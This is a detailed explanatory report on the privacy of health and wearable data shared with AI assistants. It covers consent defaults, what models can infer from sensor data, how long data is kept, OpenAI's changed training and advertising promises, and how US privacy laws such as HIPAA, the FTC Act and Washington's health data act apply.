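At the July launch, ChatGPT asked users before each use of their data unless they chose to always allow it. On 14 September OpenAI changed this for new connections, which now follow the user's general setting for plugins (ChatGPT's links to other services). That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of Health users already let ChatGPT use their data without asking each time.

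That is decent evidence of what most early users preferred, although some may just have wanted the prompts to stop. Somewhat under 30% had not made that choice, and a new user who shares their preference now has to know that the setting exists and change it. Even if she switches to "Always ask", her watch data and records stay connected until she removes them.

Her permission also covers ChatGPT's unprompted updates, so software must examine her data even when she has asked nothing. The terms can also change. In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on conversations that use connected data, but its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows such training, depending on the user's settings.

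### Broader and more confusing choices

Google's coach offers less choice at the start. Google says that anyone who enables the coach gives it access to all the health and activity data in their account, including logged or predicted menstrual cycles and symptoms. Some data, such as medical records, needs separate consent before it enters the account, but the coach can access it once it is there. A user who wants running advice without sharing her menstrual data can turn off cycle tracking, but Google says it keeps the data already collected until she deletes it separately.

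Users can hide the coach, turn it off or cut off its access to old data, each in a separate step. TechRadar reported that the August update that let users hide the coach removed it from the app's opening screen but left it running. Users decide separately whether Google may use their data for research to develop products and train its models, and they can refuse and still use the coach.

Poor wording can undermine even a separate choice like this. In July 2026 some Samsung Health users found a switch for consenting to AI training on their health data. Simons (2026), in *Samsung will kill your health data if you don't consent*, reported that anyone who turned it off saw a warning that Samsung would stop syncing their data and delete it. According to Kerns (2026), in *Samsung Health won't actually delete your data if you opt out*, Samsung clarified the next day that it would delete only a separate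 copy kept for AI training. Testing suggested that the app worked as before. Anyone who left the switch on to save years of records had therefore consented because of a false belief.

### What the signals disclose

People who choose carefully which categories of data to share can still reveal more than those categories suggest. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained an Apple model on 2.5 billion hours of watch and phone data from about 162,000 people, covering 27 measures such as steps, resting heart rate, walking speed, wrist temperature and body mass. The model learned to turn each week of data into a list of numbers, with similar lists for weeks from the same person. The researchers then applied a simple formula to these lists to predict facts about people whose data was not used in training.

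The table compares this model with a simpler method that used only the average and spread of each measure, plus age, sex and body mass index. The last column adds a second Apple model, trained on the raw pulse signal. Each score is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

| Prediction | Simple statistics | Trained model | Trained model with pulse model |
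|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Diabetes | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Respiratory infection | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The figures rise from the first column to the second because the second uses a better method on the same 27 measures. Data that someone shared years ago therefore reveals more about them now, even if they have shared nothing since. None of the 27 measures records menstrual cycles, so a user could withhold cycle data and still supply enough for a guess at whether they are pregnant.

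The combined model also estimated age to within two and a half years on average and identified sex almost perfectly, though Apple's software already uses age and sex to calculate some of the measures. Other predictions were of past diagnoses and medicines, including antidepressants.

A model with a score of 0.92 can still make many errors. If a company applied one to 1,000 women, 40 of them pregnant, and set it to catch 80% of the pregnancies, it would also flag roughly 13% of the women who weren't pregnant. The list would contain 32 pregnant women and about 125 who weren't, so about four in five names would be wrong. A doctor could not treat the list as a diagnosis, but an advertiser might still pay for it, because a woman on it would be about five times as likely to be pregnant as a woman picked at random. An employer who acted on the list could harm the women on it whether or not they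 were pregnant.

Google has trained a model, SensorFM, on far more people. Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, used more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million people. They tested the model on 13,985 others, with 35 predictions about heart and metabolic health, sleep, mental health, lifestyle and demographics. SensorFM beat a conventional method built on hand-designed features on 34 of the 35. On yes-or-no predictions, the largest version scored 0.09 higher on average than the smallest, so here too scaling up extracted more information from the sensor data. But age and other demographic facts already predict a lot of illness, so the team also compared SensorFM with a method that used only those facts. SensorFM did better on 24 of 30 predictions, and the sensor data gave no advantage on the other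 six.

Organisations smaller than Google can also make such predictions. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released wearable data from 11,894 people to qualified researchers, along with rebuilt versions of Apple's model and an earlier Google model. Their benchmark has 32 prediction tasks, ranging from medical conditions to mental well-being, and well-tuned older methods remained highly competitive with the large models on it. Schuetz and colleagues caution that the medical labels are self-reported and that nobody should read the predictions as diagnoses.

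Volunteers in research like this often give fuller consent than app users do. Participants in Apple's heart and movement study joined through a research app, gave informed consent and controlled which types of data they shared. In *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026), a Google study that combined wearable data with blood tests, 4,418 people signed an electronic consent form. Researchers also asked them for a separate authorisation under HIPAA, the US health privacy law that binds care providers and insurers but not most apps.

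However, volunteers can only consent for themselves. Once a model has learned to recognise pregnancy from their wearable data, a company can apply the model to people who never joined a study.

### Finding the person behind the data

Companies often remove names before they share body data. Device makers and exercise-focused social networks have maintained that sharing such data poses no privacy risk, according to *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*. They deny the risk of re-identification, which means working out whose data it is.

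Researchers usually test whether sensor data can identify people by recording a group, training a program on some of each person's data and checking whether it matches new samples to the right person. *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense* (Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 72 studies that had identified people from sensor signals. Of the 57 that reported the share of correct identifications, 53 reported between 86% and 100%. In one study, ten seconds of wristband movement data was enough to tell 30 people apart by their walk without error. In another, data from 50 seconds of toothbrushing was enough to identify people in a group of 51 with 96% accuracy.

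These results show that bodies produce distinctive signals, but they are less informative about the chance of finding someone in a large dataset. Only four of the 72 studies had 100 or more participants, and the largest had 421. Suppose a sample of someone's walk also matches one other person in a thousand. Among 30 people a false match is unlikely, but among a million there would be about a thousand false matches. The programs also chose from a complete list of participants, and most studies collected their data in one session or over a short period. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* uses the term "pseudo-reidentification" for results of this kind. A match reveals a person's name only if someone has a second dataset that includes names.

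Most of the studies also used detailed motion or electrical signals, some from sensors on the head or chest, and only four used the optical pulse signal common in watches. An assistant that reads Apple Health mostly receives summaries such as step counts. A long record of summaries can still be distinctive, because the more numbers it contains, the fewer people share the same combination. A week of hourly step counts contains 168 numbers. An employer that kept named results from a step challenge could in principle look for the same sequence in a dataset without names.

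Location data can make even that unnecessary. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a map of one researcher's movements over a week, on which his home and workplace were visible.

For users of connected assistants, re-identification is probably a smaller concern than what can be inferred from their data, since the company already knows whose account it is. Re-identification matters more when the company shares data without names and the user has agreed to the sharing because the data seemed anonymous.

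### People with little or no choice

A user's permission can also cover information about other people. OpenAI's health notice lists "your and your family's health history" among the information it collects, and OpenAI invites users to add to it when they set up Health. If the woman in the example enters her brother's bipolar disorder, ChatGPT has sensitive information about a man who may not know that she uses it. Doctors also take family histories without asking the relatives, but they must keep them confidential and usually record them for one patient's care. The colleague whom Claude named as the source of an engineer's stress had no say either, even though all the body data was the engineer's.

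Google limits its coach to adults. OpenAI also began with users aged 18 and over, but its current help page describes controls for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. A parent can turn Health off, which disconnects the teenager's sources and deletes the synced data but leaves existing chats in place. The parent does not have to agree before the teenager uses Health, so a parent who never opens the settings has made no decision. If the accounts are later unlinked, the restriction ends.

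Adults can also face pressure to agree. Some employers and insurers offer rewards or lower premiums to people who share activity data. Those who refuse miss out on these benefits, so the pressure is greatest on people who need the money. An employee who shares her steps, heart rate and weight to earn a bonus might also reveal signs of a pregnancy before she has told anyone at work. If the programme shared only whether she met her target with her employer, it would reveal much less.

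Insurance discounts can also put pressure on people who would rather not share their data, even when sharing is voluntary, because the price can rise for everyone else when healthier customers share. Imagine four customers whose expected claims are $100, $200, $300 and $400 a year. Without data, the insurer charges each the average, $250. The healthiest customer shares her data to get a price of $100, which raises the average for the other three to $300. Now the second-healthiest gains by sharing, then the third. Only the customer with the highest expected claims is left, and the insurer can infer from his refusal what his data would have shown. Real markets would rarely go that far, because wearables predict claims imperfectly and the law can limit what data insurers may use.

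It is less clear how often insurers already use such data. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care* warns that device makers' terms, which users rarely read, allow insurers to use the data without users' knowledge, but this does not show how common the practice is.

### Whether consent can still work

Critics argue that users cannot give informed consent because nobody can list the inferences that a future model will make, and few people read the terms that apply today. IAPP's *The digital body* adds that wearables are not designed to support meaningful consent, since many lack a screen or keyboard that could convey complex terms. This design problem matters less for connected assistants, whose users agree to the terms on a phone or computer.

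Defenders of the present approach can reply that detailed, revocable permission respects people's right to decide for themselves. Someone who finds an assistant intrusive can disconnect it after a week, whereas a patient cannot undo a blood test. The benefits may also depend on the same inferences that worry critics. Narayanswamy and colleagues gave SensorFM's predictions to a health assistant and had four clinicians rate its summaries for 31 real people. The clinicians rated them as more personal and safer than summaries from an assistant that worked directly from the wearable data. Google was testing its own system, and the test measured the quality of the text rather than anyone's health, but the result suggests that banning such inferences would mean giving up some benefit.

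The reply depends on users understanding what they are permitting, and the evidence that they do is weak. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 106 people who used a health app or wearable. Of these, 53% did not know how their device transmitted, stored or handled their data, and 57% did not know what to do or whom to contact with a question about privacy. The survey was small, did not use a random sample and did not ask about AI assistants, so the percentages may not hold for people who use those assistants. But these people are unlikely to find consent easier to understand, because they must also understand what AI can infer from their data.

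People seem able to make a simple choice about sharing their data when asked clearly. Participants in the study behind OpenMHC could share their data either with Stanford University alone or with qualified researchers worldwide. Schuetz and colleagues could release data from 11,894 of 16,993 people, so about 70% had chosen the broader option. A default would have hidden this difference in preferences. But the study began in 2015, and people who chose broad sharing in its early years were choosing who would receive their data. They could hardly have foreseen what today's models would infer from their steps and heart rate.

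Detailed permissions in consumer products have the same weakness, because they mostly control which data goes in. A user who withholds her menstrual cycle data is probably trying to keep a possible pregnancy private, but a model could still estimate from other signals whether she is pregnant. To match her wish, the company would need to ask whether the assistant may make that estimate at all, and ask again when its models become able to infer something new.

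More prompts would annoy people, and many would approve them without reading, so companies would have to use them sparingly and only for the most sensitive inferences. Specific terms can at least bind the company later. For example, Erturk and colleagues could not release their model's weights or code because of the terms participants in Apple's study had agreed to.

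## How long the data is kept, how it is reused and who can obtain it

Participants in Apple's study agreed to terms that still bound the researchers years later, but users of consumer assistants depend on terms that the company wrote and can change. By the time it changes them, a user's data may exist in several copies, some of which remain after she stops sharing.

### The copies of one reading

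Suppose the woman with the Garmin watch has a resting heart rate of 66 one morning, up from her usual 58. Garmin's app keeps the figure in her Garmin account and copies it to Apple Health, and OpenAI receives its own copy when ChatGPT next syncs. She asks ChatGPT why she feels so tired. The answer includes the 66, so the number is now in a conversation too. She replies that she wants to bring it down before a race in May, and ChatGPT stores that goal as a memory. She also asks for a one-page summary, saves it as a file and sends it to her coach.

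| Copy | How she can remove it |
|---|---|
| Garmin account | Delete it with Garmin |
| Apple Health | Delete it on the phone |
| OpenAI's synced copy | Disconnect Apple Health; OpenAI deletes the copy within 30 days |
| Conversation | Delete the chat; OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Memory | Delete both the memory and the chat it came from |
| Saved file | Delete it from ChatGPT's file library |
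| Coach's copy | Ask the coach to delete it |

Disconnecting Apple Health stops new readings from reaching OpenAI. But OpenAI warns that information already in her conversations stays there until she deletes those conversations, so the 66 would remain in her chat history even after the synced copy was gone.

Deleting the chat removes it from her account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, OpenAI then erases it from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from her account. Archiving a chat does not shorten the time OpenAI keeps it. The document gives a separate backup period only for library files in business workspaces, which may stay in backups for up to 30 more days.

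The exception for de-identified chats could matter more for health conversations than for most others. A chat that mentions a race, a rare illness and a small town may still identify a person after OpenAI has removed her name.

Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it. OpenAI advises users to delete both, and may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced data, so it should not save a user's resting heart rate as a memory unless it comes up in a chat.

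A heart rate measured at a clinic reaches ChatGPT by another route. The clinic stores it in the patient's medical record, and an intermediary, b.well, passes it on. In *Connecting Your Health Records Into ChatGPT*, b.well's chief technology officer, Qureshi, lists lab and imaging reports, diagnoses, medicines, clinical notes and hospital discharge summaries among the other data ChatGPT can receive. Qureshi promises that users can revoke access at any time, but does not say how long b.well keeps the data it has fetched. OpenAI's 30-day promise covers only OpenAI's own systems.

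### How OpenAI's training promise changed

AI companies train new models partly on users' conversations with earlier ones. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit the text, so afterwards the model contains no separate record of one person's conversation to delete. A company that promises not to train on a conversation therefore has to exclude it before training starts.

In its early help page for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI said it did not use health conversations, memories or files to train its foundation models, the large general models behind ChatGPT. With the July launch, OpenAI let ChatGPT use connected data in any conversation but kept the exclusion. On 3 November it still promised not to train on connected data or on conversations that used it, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT".

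OpenAI's Health Privacy Notice of 19 November still excludes synced data from use in improving its models, but no longer excludes conversations. Conversations that refer to the synced data, and anything drawn from that data, "may be used to improve our models" if the user's settings allow it. The only reason OpenAI gives in the notice is that this will help make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant. Its help page had the same rule by the end of November.

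In the example, OpenAI still promises not to train on the 66 in the synced copy. But it may train on the woman's question and on the answer that includes the 66, if her settings allow it. They probably do unless she has changed them, because the "Improve the model for everyone" setting, described in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.

A user can opt out of having OpenAI train on her conversations and still keep her chat history. But OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that opting out protects new conversations, so it may come too late for older ones. If she later gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the whole conversation for training even though she has opted out. A user who gives bad health advice a thumbs down could therefore let OpenAI train on the medical history she shared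 to get it.

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, which should lower the risk that a model repeats a user's details to someone else. It is harder to judge how well this works for health conversations, because the symptoms and dates that make them useful for training may also identify the user.

The notice does not specify whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November. OpenAI says only that it "may" email or otherwise notify users when it makes material changes. A woman who connected her watch in August because of the July promise could easily have missed the change.

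The same setting affects who can read her conversations. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and outside contractors to see users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or fix problems, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last of these. OpenAI logs this access and requires privacy training, but it also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review, even though the product invites them to connect their medical records.

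There is a reasonable case for training on health conversations. People's real questions are messier than benchmark questions, and their conversations show where a model misunderstands a vague complaint or fails to ask about a medicine. Better answers could help everyone, including people who never shared anything. This is a reason to collect such conversations, but it does not settle whether collection should be on by default. OpenAI could ask each Health user for permission. It would probably get fewer conversations, from a less representative group, but those users would know what they had agreed to.

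When OpenAI announced the product in January, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, was already warning reporters that the company "can change the terms of its service at any time", according to The Record's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*.

### What other companies promise

Christakis compared the five assistants launched between January and March as they stood that month. The table shows part of the comparison.

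| Product | Training on health data | Retention period | Staff access | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | No | Not specified | Limited authorised staff, for safety | None in Health |
| Claude for Healthcare | No | Not specified | Not specified | None in Claude |
| Copilot Health | No | Not specified | Not specified | Not addressed |
| Health AI (Amazon) | On "abstracted patterns" | Not specified | Strict controls mentioned | May recommend Amazon health products |
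| Perplexity Health | No | Raw data fetched when needed, not stored permanently | Not specified | Not addressed |

The row for ChatGPT is out of date. OpenAI has since become more specific about deletion and staff access but has weakened its promise on training.

Christakis credits all five companies with a no-training commitment. This is generous to Amazon, because the patterns it trains on come from customers' health data, even though they carry no directly identifying information. The promise not to train "foundation models" also does not rule out product analytics, quality improvement or statistical research across all users. A company could keep the promise and still study, for example, which users with poor sleep are most likely to pay for a subscription.

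Christakis also found that the assistants differ in how much data they take. Anthropic says Claude requests only the categories of a medical record relevant to the question, and Perplexity says it queries raw data on demand. These designs should leave fewer copies of the data than one that syncs a user's whole history in advance. However, they are worse suited to spotting a slow trend that nobody has asked about, and any data the model quotes in its answer still ends up in the conversation. The full study lists no wearable connection for Amazon's product, although Christakis's shorter article describes all five as connecting to wearables.

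If a user consents, Google may use Fitbit data, including sensor data, to develop new products or support health research, after removing names, email addresses and other direct identifiers. OpenAI excludes sensor data from research use, but that use is on by default, and users have to find a setting to turn it off. Google also tells customers that it does not use their health data for ads and that they can delete or export it at any time.

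None of these promises covers the copy another company holds. If the woman in the example disconnected ChatGPT, Garmin would still have her heart-rate history under its own terms. The same would be true of Oura or WHOOP and their customers.

When an AI company fetches medical records through an intermediary, another company handles the data. OpenAI and Perplexity both use b.well, while Anthropic and Microsoft use HealthEx. A user choosing between two assistants may not notice that her records would pass through the same intermediary with either one. A security failure at that intermediary could affect customers of both assistants.

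### How outsiders can obtain the data

OpenAI says it does not sell personal data, but it shares data with contractors that host its services, support customers and monitor safety. Its health notice also allows it to disclose data in a business transaction, to meet a legal obligation, to protect people's safety or to defend the company's rights. OpenAI itself decides whether some of these grounds apply.

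Courts have already overridden ChatGPT's normal deletion rules. In June 2025 OpenAI was under a court order to keep consumer chats indefinitely, even those that users had deleted, according to *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data*, a thread on the company's user forum. The order is no longer in force and predates Health in ChatGPT, but it shows that users could lose the ability to have their data deleted because of a dispute in which they had no part. Christakis mentions a later order, in copyright litigation, that required OpenAI to hand over millions of conversation logs.

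The police could also ask for health data. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another US campaign group, told The Record that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle such requests or whether it would tell the user. Crawford was most concerned about reproductive health, because investigators in places that restrict abortion might be interested in a chat about a missed period. He did not describe a case in which police had obtained such data from ChatGPT. The November notice permits disclosure when OpenAI believes in good faith that the law requires it, and contains no promise to tell the user first.

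A company can also pass on customers' data when it goes bankrupt or is sold. The Record reports that when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, many customers were alarmed to find their data on offer to the highest bidder. The Next Web's *Google’s $100 Fitbit Air has no screen* reports that Google bought Fitbit for $2.1 billion in 2021 and later required users to move their data to Google accounts. Google's *FAQs on privacy* gives 19 May 2026 as the last day people could use a Fitbit account. After that date, someone who had chosen Fitbit partly because it was not Google had to accept Google's terms or lose access.

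Data can leak whatever a company's terms say. Mozilla's *Fitbit Luxe*, a privacy review of one of Fitbit's trackers, describes a third-party company that synced data from fitness trackers and left its database without a password or encryption. The database exposed the names, birthdates, weights, heights, genders and locations of people who used Fitbit and other trackers. Fitbit's own security could not have prevented this, because another company held the data. The assistants now create more such connections between companies, and the data shared through them includes medical records.

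Advertising tools can disclose data without a breach or a sale. A company adds code from an advertising platform to its site or app to measure its ads, and the code can report what visitors do there. On a health site, even signing up may be revealing. Moen (2026), in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, points to US Federal Trade Commission orders against three health companies, BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral, over the use of customers' health information for advertising. None of the three sold wearables, so the cases show that data can be disclosed this way, but not that an AI coach has done so.

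OpenAI has changed its promise about advertising as well as the one about training. In July it said it would not target ads using connected data or conversations that draw on it. In its November notice, it repeats this only for synced data. OpenAI does not say that it has begun to target ads using health conversations, and it states elsewhere that it does not share conversations with advertisers. In March, according to Christakis, it kept ads out of chats about health but by default personalised other ads using past chats and memories. These rules could in principle fail to cover a memory that began in a health conversation, such as the plan to sleep better.

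### Keeping the data on the user's own machine

The surest way to stop a company from reusing or disclosing data is not to send it. Apple does much of its health processing on the user's device. People with some technical skill can run the whole assistant on their own hardware.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *HiMe*. The watch sends its readings through the phone to a server the user controls, which stores them in a database with the assistant's memory and reports. When the user asks a question, a language model on the same server queries the database. A separate check compares each number in the answer with the query result that should support it.

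Running a model over every new reading would take a lot of computing power, so HiMe has the model write simple rules, such as a heart-rate threshold, which an ordinary program checks continuously. The model runs only when a rule is met. In tests with four models, an analysis every five minutes required 49 to 121 times as much text processing as this method. With two of the models, the method also detected more of the abnormal readings that the researchers had inserted, but with the other two it detected fewer.

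Liu and colleagues tested 22 models, six of which are in the table, on records from five public datasets. An answer about the data counted as right if a real query supported it and the number was within 2% of the true value, or within half a unit for small numbers. In a harder test, the assistant had to complete a conversation of five linked requests without a mistake.

| Model | Where it runs | Right answers about the data | Numbers with no query behind them | Faultless conversations |
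|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-flash | Company's servers | 94% | 1% | 37% |
| GPT-5-mini | Company's servers | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35b-a3b | User's hardware | 91% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9b | User's hardware | 87% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-26b-a4b | User's hardware | 48% | 26% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5b | User's hardware | 0% | 47% | 0% |

The good local models almost matched the best hosted one on single questions, so users need not give up much accuracy for privacy on such questions. However, the hosted models tested were fast, cheap ones, not the strongest the companies sell. All the models struggled to avoid mistakes in longer conversations. They also did poorly at judging from wearable data how tired, stressed or ready for exercise people felt. The best local model matched people's own reports 37.5% of the time, and the best hosted one 46%.

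Hardware is another drawback. Qwen3.5-35b-a3b needed about 21 seconds for the five requests on an H200, a data-centre chip, and most home computers would take longer. The user also has to set up and secure the server, and a badly protected home server could be easier to break into than OpenAI's. Nine people without technical backgrounds used HiMe for two months and rated it between 4.00 and 4.67 out of 5 on various measures. They were a small, self-selected group, so their ratings show that some ordinary users find such a system acceptable, but not that most would want to use one.

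Storing data locally doesn't guarantee that all of it stays local. HiMe can use hosted models, and the readings it sends them leave the house. It can also deliver its answers through WeChat or Telegram, so a message saying that the user's resting heart rate has risen would pass through another company.

A model that does only one job can be much smaller. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used Fitbit records from 1,500 adults in a US research programme. For each person, a group of AI agents built on a large OpenAI model picked out patterns in the sleep data, chose supporting evidence from 22 prepared summaries and wrote advice. The team then trained small models on 1,200 of these cases to imitate the steps, and kept the other 300 for testing. The smallest model had 0.8 billion parameters, about half as many as the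 model that failed completely in HiMe.

Tan and colleagues report that this small model beat three commercial systems on every measure, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the agents. The comparison somewhat favoured the small model, which had been trained on 1,200 examples of the same task in the same format, while the commercial systems were given instructions. Medical students rated its advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. A phone may therefore soon be able to give decent sleep advice without sending any data elsewhere, but the same model could not explain a blood test or check a new medicine against an old infection.

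### Shutting the provider out

People who want a larger model usually need a company's servers. The five companies that Christakis compared all encrypt data in storage and in transit, which protects it from someone who steals a disk or intercepts the connection. But the company holds the keys and decrypts the data so that its model can process it. The company can also read the data for other purposes or hand it over to a court.

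None of the five offers encryption that would prevent the company itself from reading health conversations. A company could encrypt the history with a key that only the user holds and decrypt it on her device. A large model on a server would still need readable text, so the server would have to decrypt it inside a protected part of its processor that the company's staff cannot inspect. The user would then be trusting the design of the chip and its software more than the company's policy.

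Such protection has drawbacks in health care. A user who lost her key could lose years of history. The company would find it harder to send unprompted alerts, because it could not examine her data while her device was off. It would also find it harder to investigate a dangerous answer, because it could not see the conversation unless she shared it.

Christakis proposes a "sealed mode" that combines this kind of encryption with five other protections: no training, no advertising, a separate memory, strict limits on retention and as little human review as possible. It would cover any sensitive conversation, including one where someone types a symptom without connecting a watch or a medical record. Christakis argues that companies could offer it worldwide, because it only adds protection to conversations that people already have.

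Most health conversations bypassed OpenAI's separate health space, which suggests that a sealed mode could be bypassed too. Health questions often come up in the middle of other conversations, so a mode that users had to open would miss many of them. A mode that switched on automatically would need software to recognise sensitive topics, and would sometimes stop ChatGPT from remembering something the user wanted it to remember.

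Users of Health in ChatGPT can already partly limit how their data is kept and reused by asking their question in a temporary chat. The chat creates no memories and OpenAI does not use it for training unless they save it. It can still draw on connected data if they choose to personalise it at the start. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days and can read it during that time. The woman in the example could ask about her tired morning this way, but she would have to explain the race in May again the next day.

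## Which privacy laws apply

The law partly determines how freely a company can change its rules on stored health data. In the United States, whether the main health privacy law applies depends on who holds the data. Suppose the woman with the Garmin watch has a blood test for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months. The result is 6.1%, which doctors call prediabetes. The laboratory sends it to her hospital, and she sees it in the patient portal.

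HIPAA protects the result at the hospital. The hospital may use it without asking her to treat her, bill her insurer and run its own operations. It needs her written permission to sell the result or use it for most marketing, and it must tell her about a breach.

She then connects the portal to ChatGPT. b.well fetches the result for her, and OpenAI receives a copy. HIPAA still covers the hospital's original but not OpenAI's copy. Sara Geoghegan told The Record that sharing records this way removes their HIPAA protection, which is true only of the copy OpenAI receives. If she sends the result to a new doctor, HIPAA covers the doctor's copy, but it would not cover a copy sent to her running coach.

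### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to care providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process medical claims, and contractors that handle data for any of these. It protects a pharmacy's list of someone's prescriptions but not the same list in a discount app, as Gary Hsuanyu Liu, a scholar of health data law, explains in the Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone*.

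Christakis found that none of the five assistants launched between January and March operates as a HIPAA-covered entity. HIPAA can still apply to the same AI model in another setting. If a hospital hires Anthropic to process patients' results with Claude, for example, HIPAA applies because Anthropic is acting as the hospital's contractor. The woman's heart-rate readings never had HIPAA protection and gain it only if a doctor's office or hospital adds them to her record.

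She loses less protection by leaving HIPAA than the law's reputation suggests, because HIPAA allows many uses of health information without the patient's consent and does not always prevent leaks. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let four classes of Facebook users sue Meta together. They allege that its tracking tools collected their health information on care providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. A Texas court also struck down most of the rule that gave reproductive health information extra protection under HIPAA on 18 June 2025, according to the US health department's fact sheet *HIPAA Privacy Rule Final Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy*.

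A new HIPAA rule, which HHS announced on 16 November 2026, will make it easier to move records to apps. Hospitals and other covered organisations will have 15 days to answer a patient's request for records, down from 30, with one extension allowed (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Transfers to a personal health app will be free. The rule defines such an app as one that neither a covered organisation nor its contractor manages, so HIPAA usually will not cover the copy the app receives.

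The rule helps patients by making it easier to bring together records held in separate systems. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) reports that Kristen Valdes, the chief executive of b.well, has had to use more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. Valdes blamed an incident in her daughter's care on systems that had not shared a warning against a treatment. Her company gains when more patients move their records, but the problem is still real. The rule adds no duties for the app that receives the records.

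### What protects the data outside HIPAA

The woman still has some legal protection after her result reaches OpenAI. The table compares HIPAA with the main laws that can apply to a consumer assistant.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Care providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Limit use and disclosure; get written permission for sale and most marketing | HHS and state attorneys general |
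| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most for-profit companies | Avoid deceptive and unfair practices | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Personal health records outside HIPAA, and services connected to them | Report unauthorised access or disclosure | FTC |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Companies that do business in the state or target people there | Get consent for uses the service does not need, and separate consent for sharing | Attorney general and individuals |
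| Nevada's consumer health data law | Similar companies in Nevada | Similar consent duties | Attorney general |

The FTC Act is the broadest of these laws but has no provisions specific to health. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The act does not require a company to ask for consent before it collects health data, so whether a practice is legal often depends on what the company has promised.

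In one case, the FTC used this power against Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancy. It accused the company of promising to keep users' health data private while passing some of it to Facebook, Google and other companies. Under a 2021 settlement, Flo had to get users' consent before sharing their health information and submit to an independent privacy review. Flo paid no fine, because the FTC usually cannot impose one for a first deceptive practice.

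Geoghegan's warning that OpenAI can change its terms at any time is therefore right about future data but too strong about data the company already has. In 2023 the FTC accused 1Health.io, a genetic testing company, of widening its right to share data and applying the change to existing customers without properly telling them or getting their consent. The company paid $75,000 in a settlement that also covered security and deletion failures. If OpenAI trained on conversations from before its November change, having promised not to, the FTC could make a similar argument. But the FTC might choose not to, and users cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves.

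The Health Breach Notification Rule covers electronic health records that can draw information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. Health in ChatGPT seems to fit, since it combines hospital records with watch data for the user. A company must notify affected users within 60 days of discovering a breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the company must tell the FTC at the same time.

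A breach under this rule includes a company's own disclosure of data without the user's permission, as well as hacking. After unauthorised access, the rule treats the data as acquired unless the company has reliable evidence that it was not, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Final changes to health breach notification rule* explains. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against the discount app GoodRx, which paid $1.5 million. GoodRx had shared users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook and Google despite promising not to, and had not told the users.

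The rule barely covers permitted uses. If a user's settings validly allow OpenAI to train on her conversation about prediabetes, OpenAI has no unauthorised disclosure to report.

### Washington and Nevada

Both states require companies to get consent in advance, while federal law mostly does not require this. Their laws took effect for most companies on 31 March 2024. OpenAI acknowledges in its health notice that some information in Health in ChatGPT may count as consumer health data under these laws.

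Washington's definition covers vital signs, symptoms and bodily measurements, as well as health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A guess that a woman is pregnant, based on her steps and heart rate, would therefore count even if she had never entered anything about pregnancy.

A company may process this data as far as necessary to provide what the consumer requested. Any other processing requires the consumer's consent, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Sharing the data requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation that expires after a year. Consumers can also have their data deleted.

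It is unclear whether OpenAI's new training rule complies with this law. Answering the woman's question about her HbA1c is clearly part of the service, but training a future model on the conversation seems to go further. If so, a training setting that is on by default would be weak evidence of consent. OpenAI could reply that improving the assistant is part of providing it, or that users agreed when they set up Health. The first reply looks hard to defend, since the assistant works for people who turn training off.

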